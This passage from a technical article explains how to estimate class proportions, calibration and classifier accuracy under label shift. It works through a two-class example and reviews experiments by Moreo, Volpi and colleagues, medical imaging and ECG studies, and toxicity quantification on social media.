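The common classes have the largest calibration error, and the model must be underconfident on them because it is almost always right. On the rare classes it could be overconfident or underconfident. Either way, confidence minus accuracy is 11.5 to 60.7 points higher on the rare classes than on the common ones. If a fifth of the data moved from common to rare classes, average confidence would rise relative to accuracy by 2.3 to 12.1 points.

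Direct measurement would avoid such wide ranges, but the rarest classes often have too few labelled examples. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) considers Pl@ntNet-300K, which has 1,081 classes of plant photographs. Only 151 classes meet a minimum of 35 examples, and only 98 meet the paper's stricter minimum of 75. Even with 35 examples, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

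## Experiments that change only the class proportions

An experimenter can create label shift without changing anything else by drawing test samples from the same labelled pool as the source data, but in new class proportions. Within each class, the test inputs then differ from the source inputs only by chance. Because the pool is labelled, the experimenter can also compare every accuracy estimate with the true accuracy.

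Moreo varied only the class proportions in ten tabular data sets, each with two classes and between 1,473 and 5,473 examples. He set aside 30% of each for testing and split the rest equally between training and validation, using the validation set as labelled source data for fitting corrections. On each data set he trained logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a simple neural network. Logistic regression usually gives fairly well-calibrated probabilities, while naive Bayes, which treats all the features as independent, usually gives poorly calibrated ones. Nearest neighbours bases each prediction on the labels of the ten most similar training examples. He then drew 100 test samples of 250 examples each, choosing the share of the positive class at random between 0 and 100% each time.

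Accuracy measured on a sample of 250 varies noticeably by chance. In the A/B example at 50/50, its standard deviation is 2.4 points, so even an estimate computed from the exact class proportions and class accuracies would differ from the measured accuracy by 1.9 points on average.

Rare classes add another kind of noise. In the data set pageblocks.5, only 2.1% of the 5,473 examples are positive. Of these roughly 115 positives, about 34 are in the test part. A sample that is half positive needs 125 positives, so it has to repeat some of them. All 100 samples take their positives from the same 34 or so examples, so drawing more samples doesn't reduce this noise.

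### Estimating the new proportions

One way to estimate the target proportions $q_k$ is to invert the contingency table, as described earlier. Moreo uses a version that replaces the counts of predicted labels with mean probabilities. In the A/B example, the mean probability of B is 0.071 on members of A and 0.361 on members of B. At 50/50 it is 0.216 over the whole target, so the estimated share of B is

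$$\frac{0.216 - 0.071}{0.361 - 0.071} = 0.50.$$

On small samples, solving the equations can give impossible proportions. If a target contains no B, the model should label about 237 of 250 examples A. If by chance it labels 243 of them A, the solution is 104% A and −4% B. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Prior Shift Adaptation* (2022) traces such negative values to inconsistency between the measured contingency table and the measured shares of each label, and proposes a method that avoids them.

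The inversion also offers a partial check on the label-shift assumption. Tasche points out that if only the class mix has changed, every usable classifier should lead to the same proportions. If two classifiers lead to proportions that differ by more than chance would explain, something else has probably changed too.

#### Expectation-maximisation

The other classic method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002. It starts with the source proportions as its estimate of the target proportions, then alternates between two steps until the estimate stops changing. The first step uses the formula given earlier to reweight each example's probabilities for the current estimate. The second averages the reweighted probabilities over the target data to get the new estimate.

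At 50/50 in the A/B example, 67.5% of the examples have the reading "A" and 32.5% the reading "B". At the start there is nothing to reweight, so the first estimate of the share of B is the plain average:

$$0.675 \times 0.0447 + 0.325 \times 0.5714 = 0.216.$$

The weights are now $0.784/0.9 = 0.871$ for A and $0.216/0.1 = 2.16$ for B. After a reading of "A", the probability of B becomes

$$\frac{2.16 \times 0.0447}{2.16 \times 0.0447 + 0.871 \times 0.9553} = 0.104,$$

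and after a reading of "B" it becomes 0.768. Averaging these two values over the target gives the second estimate, 0.320. The table below continues the process. The last column is the accuracy estimate that results from averaging the reweighted probability of the original label.

| Estimate | Share of B | P(B) after "A" | P(B) after "B" | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.571 | 0.831 |
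| 1 | 21.6% | 0.104 | 0.768 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 0.165 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 38.7% | 0.210 | 0.884 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 49.5% | 0.292 | 0.922 | 0.777 |
| Limit | 50.0% | 0.296 | 0.923 | 0.775 |

The estimated share of B rises steadily towards the true share, but the accuracy estimate gets worse before it improves. After the first round it is 0.854, which is further from the true accuracy of 0.775 than plain averaged confidence is.

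Tasche shows that EM, like the inversion, returns the exact class proportions on a whole population under label shift. EM requires the model's probabilities to be correct on the source, whereas the inversion requires only a correctly measured contingency table.

Suppose the A/B model is overconfident because its logits are twice as large as they should be. The probability of B falls to 0.002 after a reading of "A" and rises to 0.640 after a reading of "B". At 50/50, EM now estimates that 28.7% of examples are B. The corrected accuracy estimate is 0.951, which is even further above the true 0.775 than the model's plain averaged confidence of 0.882.

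#### Calibrating before EM

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) therefore calibrate the model on labelled source data before running EM. Their method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant $b_k$ for each class to the usual temperature:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T + b_m}}.$$

The fitted $T$ and constants are the values that make the source labels most probable. In the overconfident example, $T = 2$ restores the correct probabilities, and EM again estimates 50%.

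The constants matter when a model's mean probability for a class differs from that class's share of the source. The A/B model from the previous section, trained on balanced data, gives B a mean probability of 36% on a source with 10% B. EM's first round would therefore estimate 36% B even on the source itself. No temperature can correct this model's probabilities, but a constant of −2.2 for class B corrects them exactly, because it divides the odds of B by nine. In general, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $b_k$ to zero shows that the best-fitting constants make the mean probability of each class equal its share of the source. EM then leaves the proportions unchanged when nothing has shifted.

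#### How well the estimators do

Moreo measures the absolute error in the estimated share of the positive class. The errors are averaged over 100 samples and given in percentage points. KDEy, the last method, fits a smooth density curve to the model's probabilities for each class, then finds the mixture of these curves that best fits the target data.

| Classifier and data | Raw count | Inversion with probabilities | EM | Calibration, then EM | KDEy |
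|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, pageblocks.5 | 33.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Naive Bayes, wine-q-white | 19.5 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Naive Bayes, spambase | 11.9 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Naive Bayes, yeast | 50.8 | 33.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 33.6 |

With logistic regression, all four estimators remove most of the error of raw counting. With naive Bayes, calibration more than halves EM's error on wine-q-white but has no effect on spambase, where EM is no better than raw counting. This is probably because naive Bayes pushes many probabilities almost to 0 or 1. Reweighting hardly changes such values, so EM's estimate stays close to its starting point. The inversion corrects for these extreme values because it measures how often they are wrong.

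For naive Bayes on the yeast data set, every method does worse than always guessing 50%, which would give an average error of 25 points. The classifier is right on only 30% of the examples in this data set. Across all 40 combinations of data set and classifier, KDEy has the best average rank, followed by the inversion, EM with prior calibration and plain EM.

### Calibration error after the shift

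Moreo also tests how well several methods calibrate the probability of the positive class on the target. He sorts the probabilities into 15 equally wide bins and squares the gap between mean probability and observed frequency in each. The score is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of examples in each bin and multiplied by 100. A score of 14.0 corresponds to a typical gap of 37 points, and a score of 1.0 to a gap of 10 points.

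Even perfectly calibrated probabilities score above zero, because the frequencies in a sample of 250 vary by chance. They would score about 1.0 if the predictions occupied all 15 bins.

The baseline, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to the source labels, so it calibrates the model for the source class proportions. LasCal (Popordanoska et al., 2024) calibrates the model for the target without target labels. Under label shift, the target's calibration error can be estimated from labelled source data, and LasCal fits the single temperature that minimises this estimate.

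| Classifier and data | Platt | LasCal | EM | Calibration, then EM | LasCal, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, pageblocks.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 23.8 |
| Logistic regression, spambase | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Neural network, cmc.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Naive Bayes, yeast | 11.8 | 11.4 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 34.7 |

The first row shows most clearly that calibration on the source doesn't hold under label shift. Platt scaling leaves a large error, and EM reduces it to roughly the level expected by chance. On spambase, all the methods are near that level, and the differences between them are not very informative.

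On yeast, the problem is the classifier rather than the shift. A model that gave every example a probability of 1 would score 33.3 on average, because the true share of positives is uniformly distributed. EM's score of 35.1 and its 50.8-point error in the proportions suggest that it assigned nearly everything to one class. A model that always answered 50% would score 8.3, better than Platt scaling's 11.8, so a lower score here isn't evidence of a more informative model.

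The last column shows the effect of correcting for the shift twice. EM is meant for probabilities calibrated to the source, as Moreo notes, but LasCal has already adjusted them to the target. Over all 40 combinations, EM applied after calibration on the source ranks best. DMCal, Moreo's own method, is close behind. It estimates the class proportions from histograms of the scores, then recalculates the frequency of positives in each bin. LasCal ranks fourth, ahead of every other dedicated calibration method.

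#### Why one target temperature can leave the bias in place

A single temperature either lowers or raises every confidence. In the A/B example at 50/50, confidence after a reading of "A" should fall from 0.955 to 0.704, which requires a temperature of about 3.5. Confidence after a reading of "B" should rise from 0.571 to 0.923, which requires a temperature of about 0.12.

The temperature that minimises Moreo's measure is about 3.1, which lowers the two confidences to 0.73 and 0.52. The calibration score improves from 8.3 to 5.2, but averaged confidence drops from 0.831 to 0.66, so the accuracy estimate goes from 5.6 points too high to about 11 points too low. The true-class gaps move further apart, from −0.014 and +0.125 to −0.23 and almost zero. Calibration error improves because most examples have the reading "A" and their probabilities are now nearly right. The accuracy estimate gets worse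 because the overconfidence on those examples no longer offsets the underconfidence on the rest.

Moreo's results show some sign of the same limitation. If LasCal's probabilities were fully calibrated on the target, their mean would equal the share of positives. For logistic regression on pageblocks.5, their mean differs from that share by 16.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 for EM. That error alone accounts for at least 2.8 of LasCal's calibration score of 5.1.

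### Predicting accuracy

Moreo's test of accuracy prediction omits plain averaged confidence but includes several methods derived from it. The next table gives the mean absolute error for logistic regression, in percentage points. "Source accuracy" means assuming that accuracy hasn't changed. LEAP, described below, estimates the target's contingency table. The LasCal column comes from fitting LasCal separately to the examples with each predicted label and then averaging.

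| Data set | Source accuracy | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | LEAP | LasCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmc.3 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| ctg.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ctg.2 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| ctg.3 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| pageblocks.5 | 32.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 24.8 |
| semeion | 11.9 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| spambase | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
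| wine-q-red | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| wine-q-white | 12.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| yeast | 13.0 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Mean | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The size of these errors depends on how much accuracy differs between the classes, which can be estimated for pageblocks.5 from the published figures. The classifier's accuracy on the original mix is 98.1%. Assuming the same accuracy on the samples, which average 50% positives, gives an error of 32.6 points, so accuracy on the samples must average about 65.5%. Both accuracies are consistent with a classifier that is right on 99.5% of the common class and only 31% of the rare one.

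With classes this unequal, thresholding is off by 12 points and LasCal by 25, errors too large to be explained by chance. The validation part has about 40 positives and the test part about 34, so the difference between their measured accuracies on the rare class has a standard deviation of about 11 points. On samples that are half positive on average, this alone would produce an error of roughly 4 points. LEAP and the difference of confidences have errors of about that size, so the scarcity of labels may explain them entirely.

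Spambase gives no information about class-dependent bias, because every method's error is within a point of the roughly 1.3 points that chance alone would produce. On wine-q-red, assuming unchanged accuracy gives an error about as small as chance allows, so the two classes must be about equally difficult. Thresholding is still wrong by 6 points, evidently because the share of examples above the cut-off changes with the class mix even though accuracy doesn't. This is the case described earlier, in which bias occurs without unequal accuracy.

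For ctg.2, LEAP does worse than assuming that nothing has changed, even though the experiment is built to satisfy LEAP's assumption. All 100 samples share one validation part and one test part, so an unlucky split would affect them all. Repeating the experiment with new splits would show whether the split is the reason.

The results for other classifiers reflect other faults as well as the bias. With nearest neighbours, thresholding has a mean error of 12.9 points, almost twice its error with logistic regression. Ten votes allow only six levels of confidence, so the fitted cut-off often can't match accuracy even on the source. With naive Bayes, the mean errors are 6.5 points for thresholding, 7.1 for the difference of confidences and 6.5 for LEAP, but these include errors of 16, 23 and 33 points on yeast. Over all 40 combinations, LEAP has the best average rank of the eleven methods, followed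 closely by the difference of confidences and then by thresholding.

EM does badly in this test, ranking below the assumption that accuracy is unchanged, although it estimates class proportions well. Moreo applies EM separately to each group of examples with the same predicted label. In the A/B example, all members of a group have the same probabilities, so their scores can't be used to estimate how many of the predictions are wrong.

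#### Why the difference of confidences does well

The difference of confidences has only two fitted numbers, an intercept and a slope, yet it nearly matches LEAP because Moreo trains it on the same kind of shift that it is later tested on. He fits the regression to 100 labelled samples drawn from the validation data in random class proportions. In the A/B example, fitting to such samples would yield the slope of 1.66 that gives the right accuracy at every mix, and would require no new labels.

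The method is exact, apart from sampling noise, if class accuracy is a linear function of class confidence. Suppose that $a_k = \alpha + \beta c_k$ for every class. Then

$$A_{\text{tgt}} = \sum_k q_k a_k = \alpha + \beta \sum_k q_k c_k = \alpha + \beta\,\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}}$$

for any proportions. Two classes always satisfy this condition, unless the model is equally confident on both, because a straight line passes through any two points. Three or more classes satisfy it only if their points happen to lie on one line. The earlier example with one hard class and nine easy ones does, since it has just two distinct points.

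So an experiment with two classes is the most favourable test for this correction, and Moreo's results don't show that it would work as well with many classes.

### Solving for the contingency table

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, treat every cell of the target's contingency table as an unknown. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ cells, each the share of target examples with a given true class and a given label. Four kinds of linear equation constrain them:

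- All the cells add up to one.
- The cells for each predicted label add up to the share of target examples with that label, which anyone can count.
- Within each true class, the labels occur in the same proportions as on the source. This is the label-shift assumption.
- The cells for each true class add up to its estimated share of the target.

The $(K+1)^2$ equations outnumber the unknowns, and versions of the method differ in which equations they use. The simplest, S-LEAP, multiplies each cell of the source table by $q_k/p_k$ for its true class. It predicts an accuracy of $\sum_k q_k a_k$, the formula from earlier sections. Another version selects $K^2$ equations from the four groups. O-LEAP uses all $(K+1)^2$ equations and finds the table with every cell between 0 and 1 that comes closest to satisfying them.

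For two classes, the selected equations have a short solution. With B as the positive class and $t_B$ as the share of examples labelled B,

$$\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}} = 1 + q_B\,(2a_B - 1) - t_B.$$

At 50/50 in the A/B example this gives $1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.325 = 0.775$, as it should.

The versions agree when all the inputs are exact, but errors affect them differently. If the estimated share of B is 60% instead of 50%, the formula above gives 0.795, which is 2 points too high, while S-LEAP gives 0.740, which is 3.5 points too low. If A were the positive class instead, the same formula would be 9 points too low. Volpi and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry, and on a chess data set with 15 classes they find that errors are concentrated in the row and column of the class whose equations they dropped. O-LEAP does not single out a class in this way, which may be why it does best on average.

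#### Comparison with averaged confidence

One of the baselines Volpi and colleagues use is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), from work by Kivimäki and colleagues, which also fills in a contingency table. It groups the target examples by predicted label and averages the model's probabilities within each group. The cells for correct predictions add up to averaged confidence, so the two methods are identical for plain accuracy. Volpi and colleagues run LasCal first so that the probabilities suit the target better.

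For the A/B example at 50/50, the tables would look like this, with a temperature of about 3.1 in the fourth column:

| Share of examples | True | CBPE, original confidence | CBPE, one target temperature | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, labelled A | 0.475 | 0.645 | 0.49 | 0.475 |
| B, labelled A | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.200 |
| A, labelled B | 0.025 | 0.139 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| B, labelled B | 0.300 | 0.186 | 0.17 | 0.300 |
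| Accuracy | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.66 | 0.775 |

The temperature nearly repairs the cells for label A and slightly worsens those for label B.

Volpi and colleagues tested the methods on 29 data sets with two classes and 24 with more, using five kinds of classifier. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 examples from each test set, with every possible mix of classes equally likely. On average, O-LEAP had the smallest errors on both groups. The difference of confidences was the best of the existing methods, particularly with more than two classes. It too learned from resampled validation data.

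With two classes, the errors of thresholding and of CBPE after LasCal increased with the size of the shift, while those of LEAP and the difference of confidences stayed fairly stable. This is the closest available test of averaged confidence under pure label shift, and the result agrees with the algebra. Miscalibration that was the same for both classes would produce the same error at every class mix. The test doesn't separate the bias of averaged confidence from the errors that LasCal introduces, however, because the baseline always includes both.

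When the shift was very small, assuming that accuracy had not changed often worked better than any other method. The more elaborate methods add noise of their own, and a small shift leaves little bias for them to remove.

With more than two classes, every method got worse at high levels of shift. The version of LEAP that estimates proportions by inverting the contingency table worsened most noticeably, although it had worked well with two classes. Replacing the inversion with KDEy solved much of the problem. Moreo tested the first version of the method, from *LEAP for CAP*, which already allowed for this replacement.

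### Telling bias from noise

A larger target sample reduces noise but not bias, so varying the sample size can separate the two. Volpi and colleagues did this for six of their largest data sets, with samples of 10 to 10,000 examples. O-LEAP's errors kept falling, though unevenly. The errors of the difference of confidences often levelled off. This happened at about 100 examples for pageblocks.5 and almost from the start for two data sets with many classes.

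This would be expected for the data sets with many classes if class accuracy isn't a linear function of class confidence. That explanation doesn't apply to pageblocks.5, which has two classes. The limit there may come from the validation data, which has only 40 labelled positives however many target examples there are. A method that levels off also isn't necessarily worse overall. On a collection of poker hands, one of the two data sets with many classes, the difference of confidences was more accurate than O-LEAP even with large samples.

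Another test gave O-LEAP the true class proportions, so its remaining errors can't come from estimating them. These errors were only a little smaller than with KDEy's estimates, so KDEy's mistakes had added little to them. The largest remaining errors occurred on a version of the iris data, which has only 150 examples. Its test set contains 45, so here too the samples of 100 repeat the same few examples. When Volpi and colleagues instead used raw counts to estimate the proportions, O-LEAP did much worse.

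#### Uncertainty in the estimates

A developer with one target sample would want to know how far off the estimated accuracy might be. Volpi and colleagues computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew new samples from the target sample with replacement and estimated the accuracy on each. They used samples of 500 examples and 500 repetitions. The intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely for both the difference of confidences and O-LEAP. The problem was worse for O-LEAP, whose intervals were narrower.

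This is probably because they resampled only the target. In the A/B example, when the inversion is used to estimate accuracy from 500 target examples at 50/50, the target sample alone gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the source has just 20 labelled members of B, uncertainty about the model's accuracy on that class raises the total to about 9 points, as calculated earlier. An interval that ignores the source uncertainty would be about a seventh of the necessary width. Resampling the labelled source data as well as the target would include both kinds of uncertainty, but with only 20 examples of B, the interval might be too wide to be useful.

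Newer estimators are designed to reduce the uncertainty by using more of the information in each prediction. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method updates the class proportions after each example, whereas EM goes through the whole target dataset before each update. The method assumes the classifier is fairly accurate and well calibrated, and it uses the examples with confidence above a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues report that predictions on these examples are nearly always right when the classifier meets their conditions.

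Calibration on the source doesn't guarantee that confident predictions will stay accurate after a shift. In the A/B example at 50/50, the confident predictions are those of A, and only 70.4% of them are correct, compared with 77.5% of all predictions. An estimator that treated them as correct would count many members of B as A and underestimate the change in class proportions. Without target labels, a developer can't check this directly, but can draw labelled source examples in new proportions and measure how accurate the confident predictions remain.

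## Evidence from real changes in population

When a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, the patients, the scanners and the rules for assigning labels often differ too. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early tumours in the oesophagus, lists season and patient selection among the causes of changing prevalence. Some studies simulate these changes by resampling medical data in realistic proportions, and others test a trained model at a second hospital.

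### Thirty medical image tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau and colleagues studied 30 medical image classification tasks. They subsampled the data to vary the class proportions, with imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. For two classes, a ratio of 10 means the rarer one makes up 9% of the data. Such proportions are plausible in medicine, but subsampling changes only how common each class is, not the images within it, so these are still tests of pure label shift.

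They examined calibration, the decision threshold and the reported performance metrics. The threshold is the probability above which a model reports the disease. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is 0.5 for probabilities that suit the current mix. But label shift multiplies the odds at every score by the factor $\lambda$ from earlier, so on the old probabilities the best threshold becomes

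$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda}.$$

When B grows from 10% to 50% in the A/B example, $\lambda$ is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.1. At 90% B, the threshold drops to 0.012, below the 0.045 that the model gives B after a reading of "A". The model should then label everything B, as the reweighted classifier described earlier does.

The extended study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), concludes that ignoring the shift can severely affect calibration, thresholds and performance assessment. It also finds that the new prevalences can be estimated accurately from the data, so a developer can adjust the classifier without labelling any deployment images. The experiments indicate that this could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice.

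### Chest X-rays from three collections

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested averaged confidence alongside average thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences. In one experiment, their model classified images for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which was present in 38% of the test images. They drew 50 samples of 1,000 images at each prevalence level, from 5% to 95%.

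All the estimators did badly under this shift. Averaged confidence was accurate only at prevalences where the model's calibration error was low. The other two estimators were very close to the true accuracy at 38% prevalence, but further from it at lower and higher prevalences. In preliminary tests, temperature scaling brought no conclusive improvement, even with a separate temperature for each predicted class.

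Flühmann and colleagues also estimated recall, which label shift doesn't change. Estimators that first fill in a contingency table did worse on such metrics because their estimates still moved with prevalence. The same happens in the A/B example. At 50/50, a table filled in from the original confidences gives 0.186 of the examples as correctly labelled members of B and 0.030 as mislabelled members of B. That implies a recall of 0.86 for B, but the true value is still 0.60.

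In another experiment, Flühmann and colleagues kept the class proportions fixed and changed the images. They added white bars to the sides of some X-rays, so that the presence of bars matched the presence of disease in 80% of the training images. The model learned to rely on the bars. When this match was less common in the test images, accuracy fell and the estimates fell too, but not far enough. When it was more common, the estimates were too low.

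They also trained models for three conditions on each of three public X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. The error in estimated accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and 5 points on the other collections. They didn't measure how the collections differed, so it isn't clear how much of the 5 points comes from differences in prevalence.

### When the inputs within a class change

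When the inputs within a class change, its accuracy and mean confidence can change too, and the error of averaged confidence gains the extra term mentioned earlier. With $g'_k$ for the gap of class $k$ on the target, the whole error is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}} - A_{\text{tgt}} = (\bar{s}_{\text{src}} - A_{\text{src}}) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, g_k + \sum_k q_k\,(g'_k - g_k).$$

The prevalence experiment on X-rays varied only the middle sum, and the experiment with white bars varied only the last one.

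The last sum can cancel the bias from label shift. In the A/B example, the share of examples with reading "B" would rise from 10.5% to 32.5% if the class mix changed to 50/50. A covariate shift could cause the same rise if "B" readings became more common but the class proportions within each reading stayed the same, so that 57.1% of examples with reading "B" still belonged to B.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
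|---|---|---|
| Share of reading "B" | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| True share of B | 50% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on A | 0.95 | 0.822 |
| Accuracy on B | 0.60 | 0.860 |
| True-class gap of A | −0.014 | +0.065 |
| True-class gap of B | +0.125 | −0.235 |
| Averaged confidence | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Estimate corrected for label shift | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| True accuracy | 0.775 | 0.831 |

Both columns have the same unlabelled data, so each method gives the same estimate in both. Under covariate shift, plain averaged confidence is right and the corrected estimate is 5.6 points too low. The gaps measured on the source no longer hold under this shift, and both have changed sign.

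#### Heart disease at a second hospital

Moving to a different hospital seldom changes only the class mix. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the test data from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke, and more of them were Black than in the training data. The third collection has only two benign cases, too few to tell whether accuracy on benign masses had changed.

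Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, applied a published model to 45,878 patients at another hospital. The model uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of each of eleven heart conditions and of having at least one. Its mean probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, although only 5.1% of the patients had it.

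The new population can't be the only cause of this overestimation, because the model also overestimated the condition on its developers' own test data, where its mean predicted probability was 34% and the prevalence was 5.3%. It overestimated the other ten conditions there too. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the overestimation by multiplying each patient's odds by the odds of the condition in the training data, which required no labels from the new hospital. With a training prevalence of 5%, for instance, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.034.

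Their results can also be used to test the label-shift assumption. Under label shift, the mean probability among patients with a condition stays the same, and so does the mean among those without it. Since the mean is higher among patients with the condition, the overall mean should fall when the condition becomes rarer.

| Condition | Prevalence, developers' test data | Prevalence, new hospital | Mean probability, developers' test data | Mean probability, new hospital |
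|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 17.7% | 16.0% | 0.354 | 0.399 |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.3% | 5.1% | 0.343 | 0.404 |
| Weak right ventricle | 7.7% | 5.8% | 0.329 | 0.356 |
| High lung-artery pressure | 12.8% | 10.8% | 0.379 | 0.402 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 6.2% | 8.8% | 0.341 | 0.374 |

In the first four rows, the condition became rarer but the mean probability rose. In the last row, prevalence rose by 2.6 points and the mean probability by 3.3. The extra cases alone can't explain the 3.3-point rise, because even if a model gave every ill patient a probability of 1 and everyone else 0, its mean probability would have risen by only 2.6 points. The scores within the classes must therefore have changed.

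There are several possible reasons. The patients were older, and some conditions needed new definitions to fit the hospital's records. The records also lacked the atrial rate, one of the model's inputs, so the model received zero as the atrial rate for every patient.

Such changes can occur even when the ranking of patients is stable. For the leaking mitral valve, the area under the ROC curve was 0.806 in both places. This is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so it stays the same if all scores rise together, whereas averaged confidence changes.

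### Two assumptions about the same scores

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare two ways to estimate how common a class is from a classifier's scores. The first assumes a stable calibration curve, so the share of positives at each score is the same in source and target. It fits this curve on labelled source data, uses it to convert each target score to a probability, and averages the probabilities. The second assumes that the distribution of scores within each class is stable, as label shift implies, and finds the class mix that best reproduces the target's scores. Averaged confidence corrected only on source data relies on the first assumption.

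They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. The table gives the share of positives in percent.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | Source share | True target share | Estimate from stable within-class scores | Estimate from stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class scores | Strong | 20.0 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Within-class scores | Weak | 20.0 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 23.9 |
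| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2 | 33.4 | 98.0 | 33.3 |

The right assumption works with either classifier, but the wrong one is tolerable only with the strong classifier. In the last row, the share of positives hardly changed, but the estimate from within-class scores rose to 98%. The weak classifier gives both classes similar scores, so only an enormous change in the class mix could account for a moderate change in the scores. Assuming a stable curve can instead make the estimate change too little. If the share of positives on the curve runs from 20% to 60%, the estimate can't leave that range, whatever happens to the population.

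Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. Their classifier was Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for toxicity. For the source data, five crowdworkers labeled each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Random sampling error was fairly small, but the two assumptions gave very different estimates. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit under the assumption of a stable calibration curve, but less toxic under the assumption of stable within-class score distributions.

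Wu and Resnick had no labels from 2022 to check which estimates were right, but a change in the scoring service provided indirect evidence. In May 2022, the service began giving many comments much lower scores. Toxicity estimates based on within-class scores immediately dropped sharply, while those based on the calibration curve moved only slightly. A sudden, lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely, so Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer assuming a stable calibration curve for these data.

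The preference also fits how toxicity arises. A comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, which suggests covariate shift. But Wu and Resnick point out that covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee a stable calibration curve. Comments with the same score can have different chances of being toxic, and if the mix of those comments changes, the share that is toxic at that score can change.

### Corrections that do harm

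González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured the harm from corrections on Amazon product reviews. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews to separate positive from negative, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They changed the inputs by varying the mix of book and electronics reviews. In every row below, half of the training reviews were positive, and errors are in percentage points.

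| Product mix | Positive reviews in target | Plain average | Inversion with probabilities | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Unchanged | 75% | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Electronics to books | 50% | 6.5 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Books to electronics | 50% | 5.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Share of books up by 50 points | 75% | 11.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Electronics to books | 75% | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

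When only the class mix changes, EM reduces the error of the plain average from 9.8 points to 1.5. When only the product changes, from electronics to books, EM triples the error because it treats the new vocabulary as a change in opinion. In the A/B example, if EM's shares were used to estimate accuracy as $\sum_k q_k a_k$, a 20-point error in the share of B would cause a 7-point error in the accuracy estimate.

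The plain average has an advantage in the rows where the class mix is unchanged, because it tends to stay near the source proportions, which are correct there. The fifth row, where both the product and the class mix change, may be more typical of real deployments, and the corrections still do much better than the plain average there. In the last row, the product changes completely and no method does well.

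González and colleagues also changed the inputs of only one class, by adding or removing positive book reviews while keeping the mix of products among negative reviews the same. The corrections became less accurate and the plain average more accurate, because the classifier's trouble with the less familiar positive reviews partly offset its usual bias.

The same can happen in medicine when a class contains subgroups. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe pneumonia cases and 65% of mild ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy on the pneumonia class is 0.80. If mild cases grow to 80% of the class, that accuracy falls to 0.71. González and colleagues note that this would be ordinary label shift if each subgroup were its own class. A developer whose source labels record severity could therefore split the class and apply the identity to the subgroups.

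A change in the meaning of the labels is harder to handle, because no method can detect it from unlabelled inputs alone. González and colleagues simulated such a change by changing the number of stars that counted as positive, and every method's error grew with the size of the change.

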